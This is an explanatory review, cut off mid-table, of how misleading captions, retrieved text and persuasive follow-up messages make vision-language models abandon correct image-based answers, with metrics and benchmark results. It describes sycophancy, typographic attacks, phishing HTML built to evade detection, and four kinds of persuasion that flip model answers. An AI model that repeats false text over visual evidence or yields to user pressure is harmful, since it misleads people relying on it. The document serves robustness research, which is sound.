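# How misleading text outside the question affects the answers of vision-language models

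## What counts as non-critical text, and the ways it can mislead

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People ask it questions about a photograph, a chart or a scan, and the input often includes other text, such as a figure caption, a passage retrieved by a search system, or notes from a patient's file. This text is non-critical when the model does not need it because the image already contains the answer. Models that answer correctly from the image alone sometimes switch to a wrong answer when non-critical text is added, and how often this happens depends heavily on the text's content.

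### How an image and its caption reach the model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, or lists of numbers. A connector converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it works with. The language model then processes the whole sequence and produces an answer. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family (anyone can download its parameters), the connector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 turns an image into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The vector that stands for a token is called its embedding, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors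 go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

Some newer models have no separate image encoder. Gemma-4 12B takes squares of 48 by 48 pixels and maps them straight into the language model's input space with a single linear transformation, so a caption placed before the image could influence the image tokens from the first layer on. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the model 797 photographs with no caption, with a matching caption and with captions from other photographs. The internal representations of the image stayed nearly the same until layer 12 of 48, then began to vary with the caption. So even without a separate encoder, the early layers process the image largely independently of the text.

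The caption and the question, by contrast, enter by the same route. Developers pass inputs to a model through a chat template, which turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's software library for running models. Special tokens show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Within a turn, each piece of content has a type, and Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates* lists only image, video and text. A caption and a question are both text, and the template for Llama 3.2 Vision prints them one after the other with no label to tell them apart. Nothing in the format marks which sentences are the task, which are evidence and which are background. A developer can write "Caption:" in front of the caption, but that label is also text, and the model has to have learned what to do with it.

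### Contradicting and off-question text

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of three sailing boats, the middle one with a red sail, and asked, "What colour is the middle sail?" The image is enough to answer the question, but the model is also given one of four captions.

| Caption | True of the photograph? | Gives a colour for the middle sail? | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The regatta took place off Kiel." | Yes | No | Off-question, true |
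| "Four boats head for the harbour." | No | No | Off-question, false |
| "The middle boat carries a blue sail." | No | Yes, a wrong one | Contradicting |
| "The library closes at six on Fridays." | Unrelated to it | No | Off-question, filler |

Contradicting text states or implies a false answer to the question. For example, if the question is what color the middle boat's sails are, "All three boats have blue sails" is contradicting text if that boat's sails are another color, even though the sentence doesn't single it out. Off-question text, whether true or false, does not address the detail the question asks about.

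Whether a false caption is contradicting or off-question depends on the question as much as on the caption. If the question were "How many boats are there?", the caption with four boats would be contradicting and the one with the blue sail would be off-question. So a false caption does not always suggest a different answer from the image. Asked about the sail's color, a model could accept that there are four boats and still answer "red", but not if it accepted that the sail is blue. In practice, contradicting text does far more harm, though off-question text does some too.

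*MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of questions about photographs, charts, paintings and radiology images, includes captions that are true but do not help answer the question. One painting's caption describes ballroom decorations that depict the sacrifice of Iphigenia and the abduction of Helen, but the question asks for the colour of a flag on a mast. The flag is pink, and the caption never mentions it. When given such captions, seven open-weight models changed between 3.4% and 13.6% of the answers they had got right from the image alone. Zhou and colleagues also tried a caption from a different image, the same words in shuffled order, and empty filler, all of the same length as the true caption. Each of these changed fewer answers than the true caption did, so the effect came partly from the caption's content and not only from the longer prompt.

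Off-question text also comes in different kinds. For a harder part of the dataset, a human annotator wrote 125 captions meant to lead a model to a wrong answer, for instance by using words from the wrong answer options while describing something else. For the sailing photograph, such a caption might be "Spectators watched from under a blue awning." This is off-question because it doesn't give the colour of any sail, but it does contain the word "blue".

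Not all benchmarks score these kinds of text separately. In *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write misleading hints for school science questions. Some hints contained contradictory information and others irrelevant details, but the main results give each model one score for both. Adding the hints lowered the accuracy of one small model, InternVL2 2B, from 91.4% to 82.35%. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the loss came from hints that pointed to a wrong answer.

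### Origins in text-only models

The habit of calling all such text "irrelevant context" is older than VLM research. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built GSM-IC, a benchmark of 58,052 examples, by adding one useless sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems in many variations. A problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, for example, gained a sentence about the age of Claire's father. Of the problems they solved in the original form, Codex and GPT-3.5 solved at most 18% under every type of insertion. Both models are long superseded, but *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found significant sensitivity two years later. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models raise the probability of any token that has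 already appeared in the prompt, an effect it named contextual entrainment. Niu and colleagues asked what colour mangoes are on the inside, after first giving the model a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (Ottawa is the capital of Canada), a false statement (bananas are green inside) or a single random word, "Promotion". Even the random word became more likely as an answer. Probabilities rose by a factor of 10 to 100, though from a very low start, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Niu and colleagues also objected to the word "irrelevant", because neither "Japan is in Asia" nor "Greece is in Asia" helps anyone name the continent Greece is on, but only the second states a wrong answer.

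### The ENTRAP-VL taxonomy

Goyal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRAP-VL*, a dataset paper from July 2026, carried this line of work over to images and replaced the four types of context with eight. They sort text along two axes. The first is association: text is *relatable* if it concerns something in the scene or associated with it, and *random* if it does not. The second is truth, with three levels. A statement can be true, it can be *contradictory* (false of this scene but possible in the world), or it can be *counterfactual* (false in the world at large). Applied to the sailing photograph, the eight conditions look like this:

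| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Relatable, true | "The boat on the left has a white hull." |
| Relatable, contradictory | "The middle sail is blue." |
| Relatable, counterfactual | "Sails work only under water." |
| Relatable distractor (a general truth about an associated thing) | "Buoys can mark the course of a race." |
| Relatable distractor, short form | "Buoys" |
| Random distractor (a general truth about an unassociated thing) | "Coffee contains caffeine." |
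| Random distractor, short form | "Coffee" |
| Random, counterfactual | "Bicycles run on milk." |

Association here depends on the scene and has little to do with ordinary categories. One item in the dataset shows the Taj Mahal and asks which flying creatures are visible above it, and the answer is birds. Kites and drones count as relatable because they fly, while cats and fish count as random even though they are animals, like birds.

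The contradictory level is possible only because there is a picture. Goyal and colleagues use a photograph of a doormat that reads "welcome". The statement that the mat reads "departure" is false of this mat but could be true of another. Without the photograph, there would be no particular mat to check the statement against, only general knowledge of the world. The scheme also has no "random contradictory" condition, because a statement unrelated to the scene cannot contradict it.

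Goyal and colleagues anticipate the objection that a written description of a scene could replace the picture. They reply that such a test would measure whether a model stays consistent with an earlier sentence, not whether text can override what the model takes from an image. The objection still has some force, because an arithmetic problem about Jessica and Claire also describes a situation that a further sentence could contradict. But it does not affect the narrower claim that Goyal and colleagues settle for, that the contradictory level has no place in tests that check statements only against general knowledge.

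The dataset's "contradictory" category is broader than "contradicting" as defined above. For the question "What color is the bed?", its contradictory statements include claims that the bed is made of glass and that it has toys on it. Both are false of the picture, but neither gives a colour, so both are off-question. The "departure" statement, however, directly answers the question about the mat and is contradicting. A single score for the contradictory condition would therefore mix the two kinds, and comparing them requires first sorting the statements by whether they answer the question.

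The dataset has 1,500 items. In 800 of them, the image and question stay fixed while the added text varies across eight conditions, with three statements for each, giving 19,200 image-and-text combinations. The other 700 add distracting images to questions that need no image. The paper provides vocabulary and test material and, by design, reports no model results. The dataset's own curators judged what is relatable to a scene.

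### False premises, insistent users and words in the picture

Three other problems look similar and have their own benchmarks.

With a false premise, the error is in the question. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes such questions as asking for information that presupposes an absent object. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) generates them from templates, such as one that asks whether an absent object is to the left or right of a present one. For the sailing photograph, an example might be "Is the rowing boat to the left or to the right of the red sail?" The model should point out that there is no rowing boat or decline the comparison. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) repeats false premises over several turns of a dialogue and measures, among other things, whether the model explicitly corrects them. With a misleading caption, the question is sound and has an ordinary answer, "red".

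The second problem is sycophancy, which *PENDULUM* (2025) defines for multimodal models as output that contradicts the visual evidence in order to agree with the user's stated belief. In its example, a user wrongly hints that there are "two players", and two models repeat the error. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) names MM-SY (2024) as the first benchmark of this behaviour in VLMs. On that benchmark, models revised correct answers under pressure from the user.

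Goyal and colleagues treat sycophancy as a special case of text influencing a model's answers, in which the text is an opinion stated by the user. Such an opinion can differ little from other misleading text. "I'm sure the middle sail is blue" and a caption with the same claim contain the same wrong answer, and if a developer pastes the caption into the user's message, both appear under the same speaker marker. Only the wording then shows that one is a person's belief and the other a description. Results on sycophancy may therefore apply to captions, but a test with an insistent user also measures deference to that user, which a caption does not necessarily trigger.

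Misleading text can also appear inside the image. If someone painted "BLUE" across the red sail, the word would reach the model as pixels, just as the sail does. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *SCAM* (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs of such attacks and found that they significantly reduce the accuracy of VLMs, though less so when the VLM contains a larger language model. Telling a model to trust the image over the text would help little here, since the misleading text is part of the image.

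### Where misleading text comes from

A model can receive misleading text without anyone planting it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for material related to a question and adds what it finds to the prompt. Goyal and colleagues name this as the practical setting for their dataset. A search about the sailing photograph might return an accurate report on another race, in which the middle boat had a blue sail, unlike the one in the photograph. A figure caption can end up under the wrong chart when someone reorders a document. A patient's notes may describe a shadow on the lung that was there in spring but is missing from today's scan. Goyal and colleagues call statements like these contradictory, and each becomes contradicting text when someone asks about the detail that differs.

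Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of how often plain retrieval produces text that bears on the answer. For one part of their dataset, they retrieved captions from a large collection by textual similarity and wanted only those irrelevant to the question. A language model judge checked every caption and rejected 9.6% for giving away an answer or contradicting it. The judge was probably too strict, since two human auditors found a leaked answer in only 36% and 22% of the rejected items they examined.

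## How robustness is measured

Researchers test whether a caption misleads a model by asking it the same question twice, once with the image alone and once with the image and the caption, and comparing the answers. Not all researchers count the same things in these pairs of answers, so the same results can yield very different headline figures.

### Comparing two runs question by question

The first run gives the model's image-only accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly with no text except the question. Zhou and colleagues use the broader term grounding strength for accuracy from either the image or the text alone. In the second run, researchers add the text but keep the same image, question wording and answer options. Some add a third run with the text but no image, to see which answer the model gives from the text alone.

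Suppose a model answers 200 questions about photographs, first from the images alone and then with a caption for each photograph that states a false answer. It gets 150 questions right without the captions and 126 right with them. That is a net loss of 24 right answers, but comparing the two runs question by question shows that more than 24 answers changed.

| | Right with the caption | Wrong with the caption | Total |
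|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the image alone | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong from the image alone | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

In the second run, the model got 30 questions wrong that it had answered correctly in the first, and got 6 right that it had answered incorrectly. Of its 74 wrong answers in that run, 40 repeat the caption's claim and 34 are wrong in some other way. These counts are enough to calculate four common measures.

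| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Image-only accuracy minus accuracy with the text | 75% − 63% = 12 points |
| Flip rate | Right answers that became wrong ÷ answers right from the image alone | 30 ÷ 150 = 20% |
| Repair rate | Wrong answers that became right ÷ answers wrong from the image alone | 6 ÷ 50 = 12% |
| Text-following share | Answers that repeat the text's claim ÷ (those answers + correct answers) | 40 ÷ (40 + 126) = 24% |

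Three reports could therefore describe the same results differently and all be correct. One could say that false captions lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points, another that they made a fifth of its right answers wrong, and a third that its answers matched the caption about a quarter of the time. The last figure, the text-following share, leaves out the 34 answers that match neither the image nor the caption. With those included, 40 of 200 answers, or 20%, match the caption. The flip rate is also 20%, but it counts different answers.

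The first three measures are linked:

accuracy drop = (image-only accuracy × flip rate) − (share wrong from the image alone × repair rate)

In the example, this is 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.12. A weak model has fewer right answers that can become wrong and more wrong ones that can become right, so its accuracy can stay almost level while many of its answers change. This happened with LLaVA-1.5-7B on MoGround. It answered 941 of 2,067 questions about images correctly from the image alone. Adding captions that did not contain the answer made 128 of those answers wrong and corrected 107 others. InternVL3-8B, a much stronger model, answered 1,810 correctly from the image alone. With the captions, 61 of those answers became wrong and 37 others became right. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.2 for InternVL3-8B, but their flip rates were 13.6% and 3.4%.

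The accuracy drop matters most to someone deciding whether to include captions in a system, because it accounts for the answers that captions correct, which benefit users. The flip rate is better for testing whether text can override something the model had read correctly.

Many of the repairs were probably luck, because the MoGround captions gave no answer to the question. A model that is unsure among four options and switches to another will sometimes land on the right one. On multiple-choice questions, a flip can also be the loss of a lucky guess, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they write that their flip rate always measures a capability that the model has and then loses. If we assume, crudely, that a model either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random, then about 40% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers were lucky guesses, against about 5% of InternVL3-8B's. Flip rates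 therefore probably overstate how much more distractible weak models are.

A caption can also weaken a correct answer without changing it. Researchers can measure this with the answer margin, which is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong option. If adding a caption shrinks the margin from 4 to 1, the answer stays the same, but a smaller change in the scores would now overturn it. Measuring the margin requires access to the model's internal scores, which are not available for some models.

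The text-following share applies only when the text suggests an answer to the question. Text unrelated to the question suggests no answer, so only the accuracy drop, the flip rate and the repair rate can measure its effect.

### The text preference ratio

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, use a measure that resembles the text-following share but differs from it in two ways. They compare the model with itself and leave the correct answer out of the formula. Each question gets three runs: image only, text only, and both together. They then keep only the questions for which the image-only answer and the text-only answer differ. Within that set, p_img is the proportion of questions for which the answer given both inputs equals the image-only answer, and p_txt is the proportion for which it equals the text-only answer. The ratio is:

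text preference ratio = p_txt ÷ (p_txt + p_img)

The 200 questions above are not enough to calculate this ratio, because we also need to know what the model answers from the text alone and which wrong answers it gave from the image alone. Suppose it always repeats the caption's claim when it sees only the caption, and that for 10 questions it gave that same wrong answer both from the image alone and with both the image and the caption. Those 10 are excluded, leaving 190 questions and 30 answers that repeat the caption. Suppose another 140 answers match the image-only answer, consisting of the 120 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The ratio is then 30 ÷ (30 + 140), or 18%, compared with a text-following share of 24%.

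The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. On VQAv2, a collection of everyday questions about photographs, false text reduced the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B to 59% of its original level and that of Molmo-7B-D to 65%. Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly worse on this measure but much better on the text preference ratio, which was 29% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 59% for Molmo-7B-D. The most likely explanation is that false text often led Qwen2-VL-7B to an answer that matched neither its own earlier answer nor the text.

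A high ratio isn't always a fault. Deng and colleagues calculate it for three kinds of text: a description that supports the correct answer, one that supports a wrong answer, and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. For a question about the green vegetable on a pizza, the correct description mentions pepper slices and the false one mentions broccoli florets. When the text is right and the model has misread the image, a user would want it to switch to the text's answer. With the Wikipedia passage, the "text-only answer" is a guess or a statement that the model doesn't know, so the ratio hardly measures trust in the text. The ratio is most informative for false descriptions, but even then it should be reported with an accuracy figure.

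Deng and colleagues report normalised accuracy, which is accuracy with the text present, divided by image-only accuracy. In the worked example it is 63 ÷ 75, or 84%. It can exceed 100% when repairs outnumber flips, as it did for Claude Sonnet on VQAv2 with false text (102%).

### Scoring a free description

Multiple-choice and short answers are easy to score. A paragraph describing a chart is harder to score because the model may never mention the detail that is wrong in the caption.

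*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 figures from scientific papers. For 100 of the figures, GPT-4o rewrote the caption to make two or three claims false while keeping about 70% of it correct. Wrong numbers were 20% to 40% off the true value, and the false claims concerned secondary details such as a minor trend, never the most noticeable feature. Each model being tested then saw the figure with the altered caption and described the figure in its own words.

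GPT-4o also acted as the judge. For each false claim, it received two statements in random order, one matching the caption and one matching the figure, and chose the one closer to the description. It could choose a third option if the description did not address the point.

The paper defines the resulting score in its main text as the proportion of false claims for which the description follows the image rather than the caption. The main text does not specify how to count claims that the description does not address, but the appendix excludes them from the denominator.

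caption-resistance score = claims on which the description follows the image ÷ claims that the description addresses

Suppose a caption makes three false claims, and a description contradicts the first, repeats the second and never mentions the third. The score is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, because the unmentioned claim is excluded. It would be 67% if that claim counted as resistance and 33% if it counted as failure.

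The rule is reasonable because a model that never mentions a minor trend has neither believed nor resisted the caption's claim about it. But it makes the score depend on how much a model writes, since the false claims concern secondary details and a short description could easily skip many of them. A model that addresses 20 false claims and gets 18 right scores 90%, the same as one that addresses 200 and gets 180 right. A fair comparison would need to report the number of claims each model addressed alongside its score.

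The judge's choice can also make a misreading look like trust in the caption. If a bar stands at 14, the caption gives 18 and the model's description gives 17, the caption's statement is closer to the description, even if the model only misread the axis. The score isn't one minus a flip rate, because the formula contains no image-only run to show whether the model could read the bar without the caption.

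SciFigBench also has a broader "resistance score", based on 750 questions that either contain a false premise or can't be answered from the figure. It does not include the altered captions. A clear refusal to go along with the question scores 1, a hedged answer 0.5 and acceptance 0.

### Ruling out other explanations

When researchers add text, a model's answer can change for reasons that have little to do with what the text says. Good studies control for these reasons.

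Any extra text makes the prompt longer, and that alone can change an uncertain answer. Across the seven models Zhou and colleagues tested, filler of the same length as the real captions flipped 3.6% of right answers on average, while the captions flipped 7.8%. Nearly half of the captions' flip rate could therefore have come from adding any text of that length. Without the filler comparison, the whole 7.8% would seem to come from the captions' content.

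Many developers have a model select its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature above zero, some answers will differ between two identical runs. Deng and colleagues and Oamen and colleagues set it to zero. If a study uses a higher temperature, repeating the image-only run would show how many answers change without any added text.

A change of answer tells us little about distraction if the question needs outside information or the caption gives away the answer. Of the studies compared here, MoGround checks for these problems most thoroughly. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 for photographs and charts, Gemini 3 Flash for paintings and radiology) wrote multiple-choice questions from real images and captions. The same model then answered each question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. A question about the image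 stayed in the dataset only if the model was right with the image alone, right with both and wrong with the caption alone. Questions about the caption had to pass the same test with the image and caption swapped.

The filter rejected 74.5% of the 14,373 candidate questions, leaving 3,671. The rejection rate was highest for charts, at 85.9%, and lowest for radiology, at 46.9%. The filter also rejected some sound questions, because the model had instructions to guess when it didn't know the answer, and a correct guess was enough to remove a question. With four options, it would guess right from a useless caption about a quarter of the time.

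The filter may also make captions look less harmful than they are. It kept only questions that the checking model answered correctly with both inputs, so it removed any question on which the caption had misled that model. This probably removed some of the most distracting captions.

Since one model had both written and checked each question, Zhou and colleagues gave 240 of the questions to the other model. They report average agreement of 94%, with 99.2% for questions about captions and 88.3% for questions about images, which is the relevant figure here. Two members of the team also checked 250 questions by hand and found that only the intended source gave the answer in 97.6% and 96.8% of cases. Other faults, mostly questions with the wrong option marked as correct, lowered the share with no fault to 93.6% and 92.8%.

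An error rate of 6% or 7% matters when the effect being studied is about as large, so Zhou and colleagues recalculated the flip rates using only the 112 image questions that had passed the human check. The rates rose for three models and fell for four, and none changed by more than 1.7 points. If faulty questions had been causing the flips, the rates should have fallen for every model.

A false description has to lead a model to a wrong answer when the model can't see the image. Deng and colleagues tested this on VQAv2 by withholding the images. GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions correctly from the supporting descriptions and 18% from the false ones, so most of the descriptions worked as intended. Molmo-7B-D got 35% right from unrelated Wikipedia passages, presumably by guessing from the question. A model can also guess this way when it has the image, so image-only accuracy overstates how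 often it gets the answer from the image.

**Matching prompts.** Deng and colleagues put a sentence before the added text warning the model that the text might contain errors. The warning is the same for true, false and unrelated text, so results for those three can be compared. But the difference from the image-only run reflects the combined effect of the text and the warning, and the results describe models that have been warned. The order of the inputs also has to stay the same, because Deng and colleagues found that one model, Phi3.5, relied more on the text when it came before the image.

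The problem is larger when the false text comes as a reply to the model's answer, because being asked again might be enough to make a model change its answer. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a question, then claimed in the next message that a different answer was correct. The matching control is a second message that asks for the answer again without making any claim about it.

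A model that ignored every caption would have a flip rate of zero, but it would fail on questions that require information from the caption. Deng and colleagues account for this by including descriptions that support the correct answer and averaging accuracy over all three kinds of text. MoGround accounts for it by including questions about the captions.

False text from a single language model may share a style that misleads some models more than others. GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions for Deng and colleagues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the persuasive messages for Zhang and colleagues. Both writers were also among the models tested, and we don't know whether a model is misled less by its own writing than by another model's. Oamen and colleagues had Mistral Large 3 write a second set of altered captions for 50 figures. GPT-5.2 scored 0.89 with either writer's captions, which is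 reassuring, but they report this comparison on captions for no other model.

When a language model marks the answers, people need to check its marks by marking a sample themselves. Oamen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with human ones for 120 descriptions. The two ranked the four models similarly, but GPT-4o's scores were 15 points lower on average (out of 100), and it found invented content in only 2 of the 30 descriptions where people had found it. The researchers also had Mistral Large 3 mark 344 answers to reasoning questions, and it agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. Neither check covered the judgements behind the caption-resistance score. Those judgements may well be more reliable, because choosing between two given statements is easier than grading a whole description, but nobody has shown that for this benchmark.

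### Why published figures are hard to compare

Even with good controls, the studies score different questions in different formats.

| Study | Text added | What enters the score | Form of answer | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Captions that do not answer the question | Questions that each model got right from the image alone | Choice of four options | Flip rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Persuasive messages that state a false answer | 920 questions that all 11 models got right at first | Multiple choice | Accuracy after each message |
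| Deng and colleagues | Supporting, false and unrelated text | All questions for accuracy; those with differing image-only and text-only answers for the ratio | Mostly short answers | Normalised accuracy, text preference ratio |
| Oamen and colleagues | Captions with two or three false claims | False claims that the description addresses | Free description | Caption-resistance score |

The choice of questions can change the result even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Zhang and colleagues built a test set called CONTEXT-VQA by starting with 2,000 questions and keeping the 920 that every model had answered correctly. Every model therefore starts at 100%, no answer can improve, and the accuracy drop equals the flip rate. In the worked example, this filter would keep the 150 questions that the model first got right, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 80%. The same answers would then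 give a 20-point drop instead of a 12-point drop.

Keeping only the questions that every model answered correctly allows all models to be tested on the same questions, but the weaker models' errors determine which questions remain. InternVL3-8B got 91.8% of the original 2,000 right, or about 1,836, and the test uses half of those. The remaining questions are probably the easier ones, on which answers should be harder to shift. However, Zhang and colleagues used the wrong option that the models had found most plausible on average as the false answer, which should make answers easier to shift. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

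Zhou and colleagues instead judged each model on the questions it had answered correctly. This keeps every question a model got right, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's flip rate is then based on 941 questions and InternVL3-8B's on 1,810, and the two sets differ in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues test repeated persuasion by sending a model up to four messages per question. After each round, they measure accuracy as the share of all 920 questions still answered correctly. Once the model switches to the false answer, they stop and count that question as wrong in all later rounds. Accuracy therefore cannot rise between rounds, even if the model would have returned to the right answer. Only the first round is comparable with a single-caption test, and even that round involves a user who insists on the false answer.

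The answer format also affects what is measured. A multiple-choice test lists the false answer before the caption mentions it, and the model has to choose one of the options. It can't reply that the sail looks red although the caption calls it blue, which is arguably the most useful answer. In a free description it can, but the result then depends on how that reply is scored. A judge like the one in SciFigBench would probably count it as following the image. Under exact matching, it could match neither the image-only nor the text-only answer, and so be left out of the text preference ratio.

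Small samples also make it harder to compare models. In the worked example, a flip rate of 30 in 150 (20%) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 27%, so a second model with a measured rate of 25% might have the same true rate. The hand-written part of MoGround has only 63 questions about images, so a single answer changes the flip rate by at least 1.6 percentage points.

Readers could work around most of these differences by calculating whichever measure they needed if studies published the four counts in the first table above, along with the number of wrong answers that repeat the text's claim. Zhou and colleagues report enough data to calculate the four counts, which show a fourfold difference in flip rate between LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B even though their accuracy fell by similar amounts.

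## Captions that state a false answer

When added text states a false answer to the question, vision-language models often repeat that answer, even if they answered correctly from the image alone. No other kind of non-critical text lowers accuracy as much. The loss ranges from nothing to more than four fifths of a model's right answers, depending on the model, the text, the questions and the prompt.

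### How far accuracy falls

Deng and colleagues tried their true descriptions, false descriptions and unrelated Wikipedia passages on the same questions. GPT-4o had instructions to give the true and the false description of an image a similar sentence structure, so that they would differ in little except the answer. Two open-weight models had these accuracies on VQAv2:

| Text added | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
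|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| True description | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| False description | 28.7% | 50.8% |
| Unrelated passage | 79.4% | 83.7% |

The false description lowered the two models' accuracy by 51 and 35 points, while the unrelated passage lowered it by less than 2. So almost all of the loss came from the false information about the answer. The true description raised accuracy by 13 and 7 points.

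The full experiment tested ten models, four of them proprietary, on 5,500 questions in four tasks. The accuracies below are averages over the ten models, and the last column shows the change for the least and most affected models.

| Task | Questions | Image alone | With false text | Range of change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | 1,000 | 74.6% | 46.0% | +1.3 to −50.8 |
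| Documents (DocVQA) | 1,000 | 72.8% | 41.9% | −2.4 to −48.9 |
| Mathematics with figures (MathVista) | 1,000 | 45.8% | 28.0% | −7.0 to −28.4 |
| Brands of websites | 2,500 | 84.2% | 70.1% | +1.1 to −46.0 |

With false captions, the models kept about 60% of their original accuracy on photographs, documents and mathematics. Accuracy fell by fewer percentage points in mathematics only because it was lower to begin with.

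In the fourth task, a model sees a screenshot of a web page and the page's HTML, and has to name the brand the page belongs to, which is a step in detecting phishing sites. The false text is HTML that contains another brand's name, since the operator of a phishing site can write anything there to evade detection. Models kept 83% of their accuracy on this task, perhaps because a logo is easy to read and a brand name in code is a less direct answer than a one-sentence description. Deng and colleagues did not test that explanation. The accuracy of one model, Molmo-7B-D, still fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

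Zhang and colleagues put models under more pressure by arguing for the false answer in a follow-up message. They used four kinds of message:

- Repetition insists on the false answer without giving reasons.
- A logical appeal argues from supposed details of the image, for instance that a bird in flight has folded wings.
- A credibility appeal claims expertise, such as a career in image analysis.
- An emotional appeal describes the scene in language meant to evoke a mood that fits the false answer.

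After one message, accuracy dropped by an average of 48.2%. The test kept only the 920 questions that all 11 models had first answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Across four kinds of message, about 19,500 of the 40,480 answers became wrong.

The 48% figure covers only questions that every model answered correctly without persuasion, so the rate across all questions could be different. Losses also varied widely between models, from 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84% for GPT-4o mini. The closest figure from Deng and colleagues is for everyday photographs, where the average model lost 38% of its accuracy when given false descriptions. However, this is a net loss in accuracy rather than a flip rate.

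As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B neutral messages of the same length instead of persuasive ones. Accuracy stayed close to 100% over four rounds, so for these two models the false claim caused nearly all of the accuracy loss seen with persuasive messages. They did not run this control on the other nine models.

Further messages had less effect. Average accuracy was 51.8% after the first, 43.9% after the second and 40.6% after the fourth. The second message changed only about 15% of the answers that the first had not, probably because the first had already changed the least certain ones. Models also became less confident in the answers they kept. Of the answers that InternVL3-8B kept through all four rounds, 84.9% had a probability above 99% before any persuasion, but only 38.8% still did by the end.

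### Which models and questions are most affected

Larger models resist false text better, but Deng and colleagues found a smaller gain on documents than on photographs. When given false descriptions, versions of LLaVA-NeXT with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters had accuracies of 28.7%, 37.6% and 42.9% on photographs and 10.0%, 11.0% and 15.1% on documents. The largest version scored 64% when given the documents alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off in InternVL3, whose versions with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters kept 42%, 61% and 65% of their right answers after one misleading message.

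Size also affects whether a model follows true text more often than false text. When the image and the text led to different answers, the smallest LLaVA-NeXT followed the text about 86% of the time, whether the text was true or false. The middle version followed true text 12 percentage points more often than false text. The largest followed both less often, but the gap did not widen.

Accuracy on questions about images is a poor predictor of robustness. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered 86.7% of Zhang and colleagues' 2,000 initial questions, 11 points more than InternVL3-1B. But it kept 18.3% of its correct answers through four rounds of persuasion, while InternVL3-1B kept 25.9%.

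Phi3.5 relied more on text placed before the image than on text placed after it, whether the text was true, false or unrelated, though Deng and colleagues tested the order only on this model. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference ratio only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2% averaged over the three kinds of text.

A model's confidence in its answer from each source also predicts which source it will follow. Deng and colleagues estimated this confidence from the probability the model assigned to its answer when given only the image or only the text. Models mostly kept the image's answer when confidence was high for the image and low for the text, and mostly switched to the text's answer when the reverse was true. When confidence was low for both, they often gave an answer that matched neither.

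This may help explain why some questions are easier to corrupt than others. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the first message misled models on about 47% of questions about an object's attributes, 48% of those that asked them to recognise an object, 64% of spatial questions, and 78% of questions that needed reasoning or outside knowledge. A model cannot simply read the answer to the last kind from the image, so a plausible argument can mislead it more easily. The order of the question types is probably more reliable than the exact rates. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, the rates average about 56%, but the overall figure is 48%, so the two calculations must differ somewhere.

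The kind of message also mattered. On average, models lost 57% of their right answers to logical appeals, 49% each to repetition and credibility appeals, and 39% to emotional appeals. Some models showed opposite patterns. Against logical appeals, GPT-4o kept 80% of its answers and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 43%, but against repetition, GPT-4o kept only 26% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 82%.

### How wording changes a model's score

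*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) varied the wording of the false text while keeping the images the same. The study used 499 AI-generated images of scenes that defy common sense and 499 ordinary photographs. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer, and three sentences (one true, one false and one unrelated). For the AI-generated images, the false sentence describes the ordinary scene a person would expect. For example, one image shows a fork being used to eat soup, and the false answer is a spoon.

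Gemini 3 Flash also wrote two milder versions of each false sentence. The mildest is hedged and claims only that the scene resembles something. The next makes the claim plainly but leaves out identifying details. The original is the longest, at 17 words on average, and two thirds of these sentences assert outright what the image shows. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored as follows:

| Text added | Unusual images | Ordinary images |
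|---|---|---|
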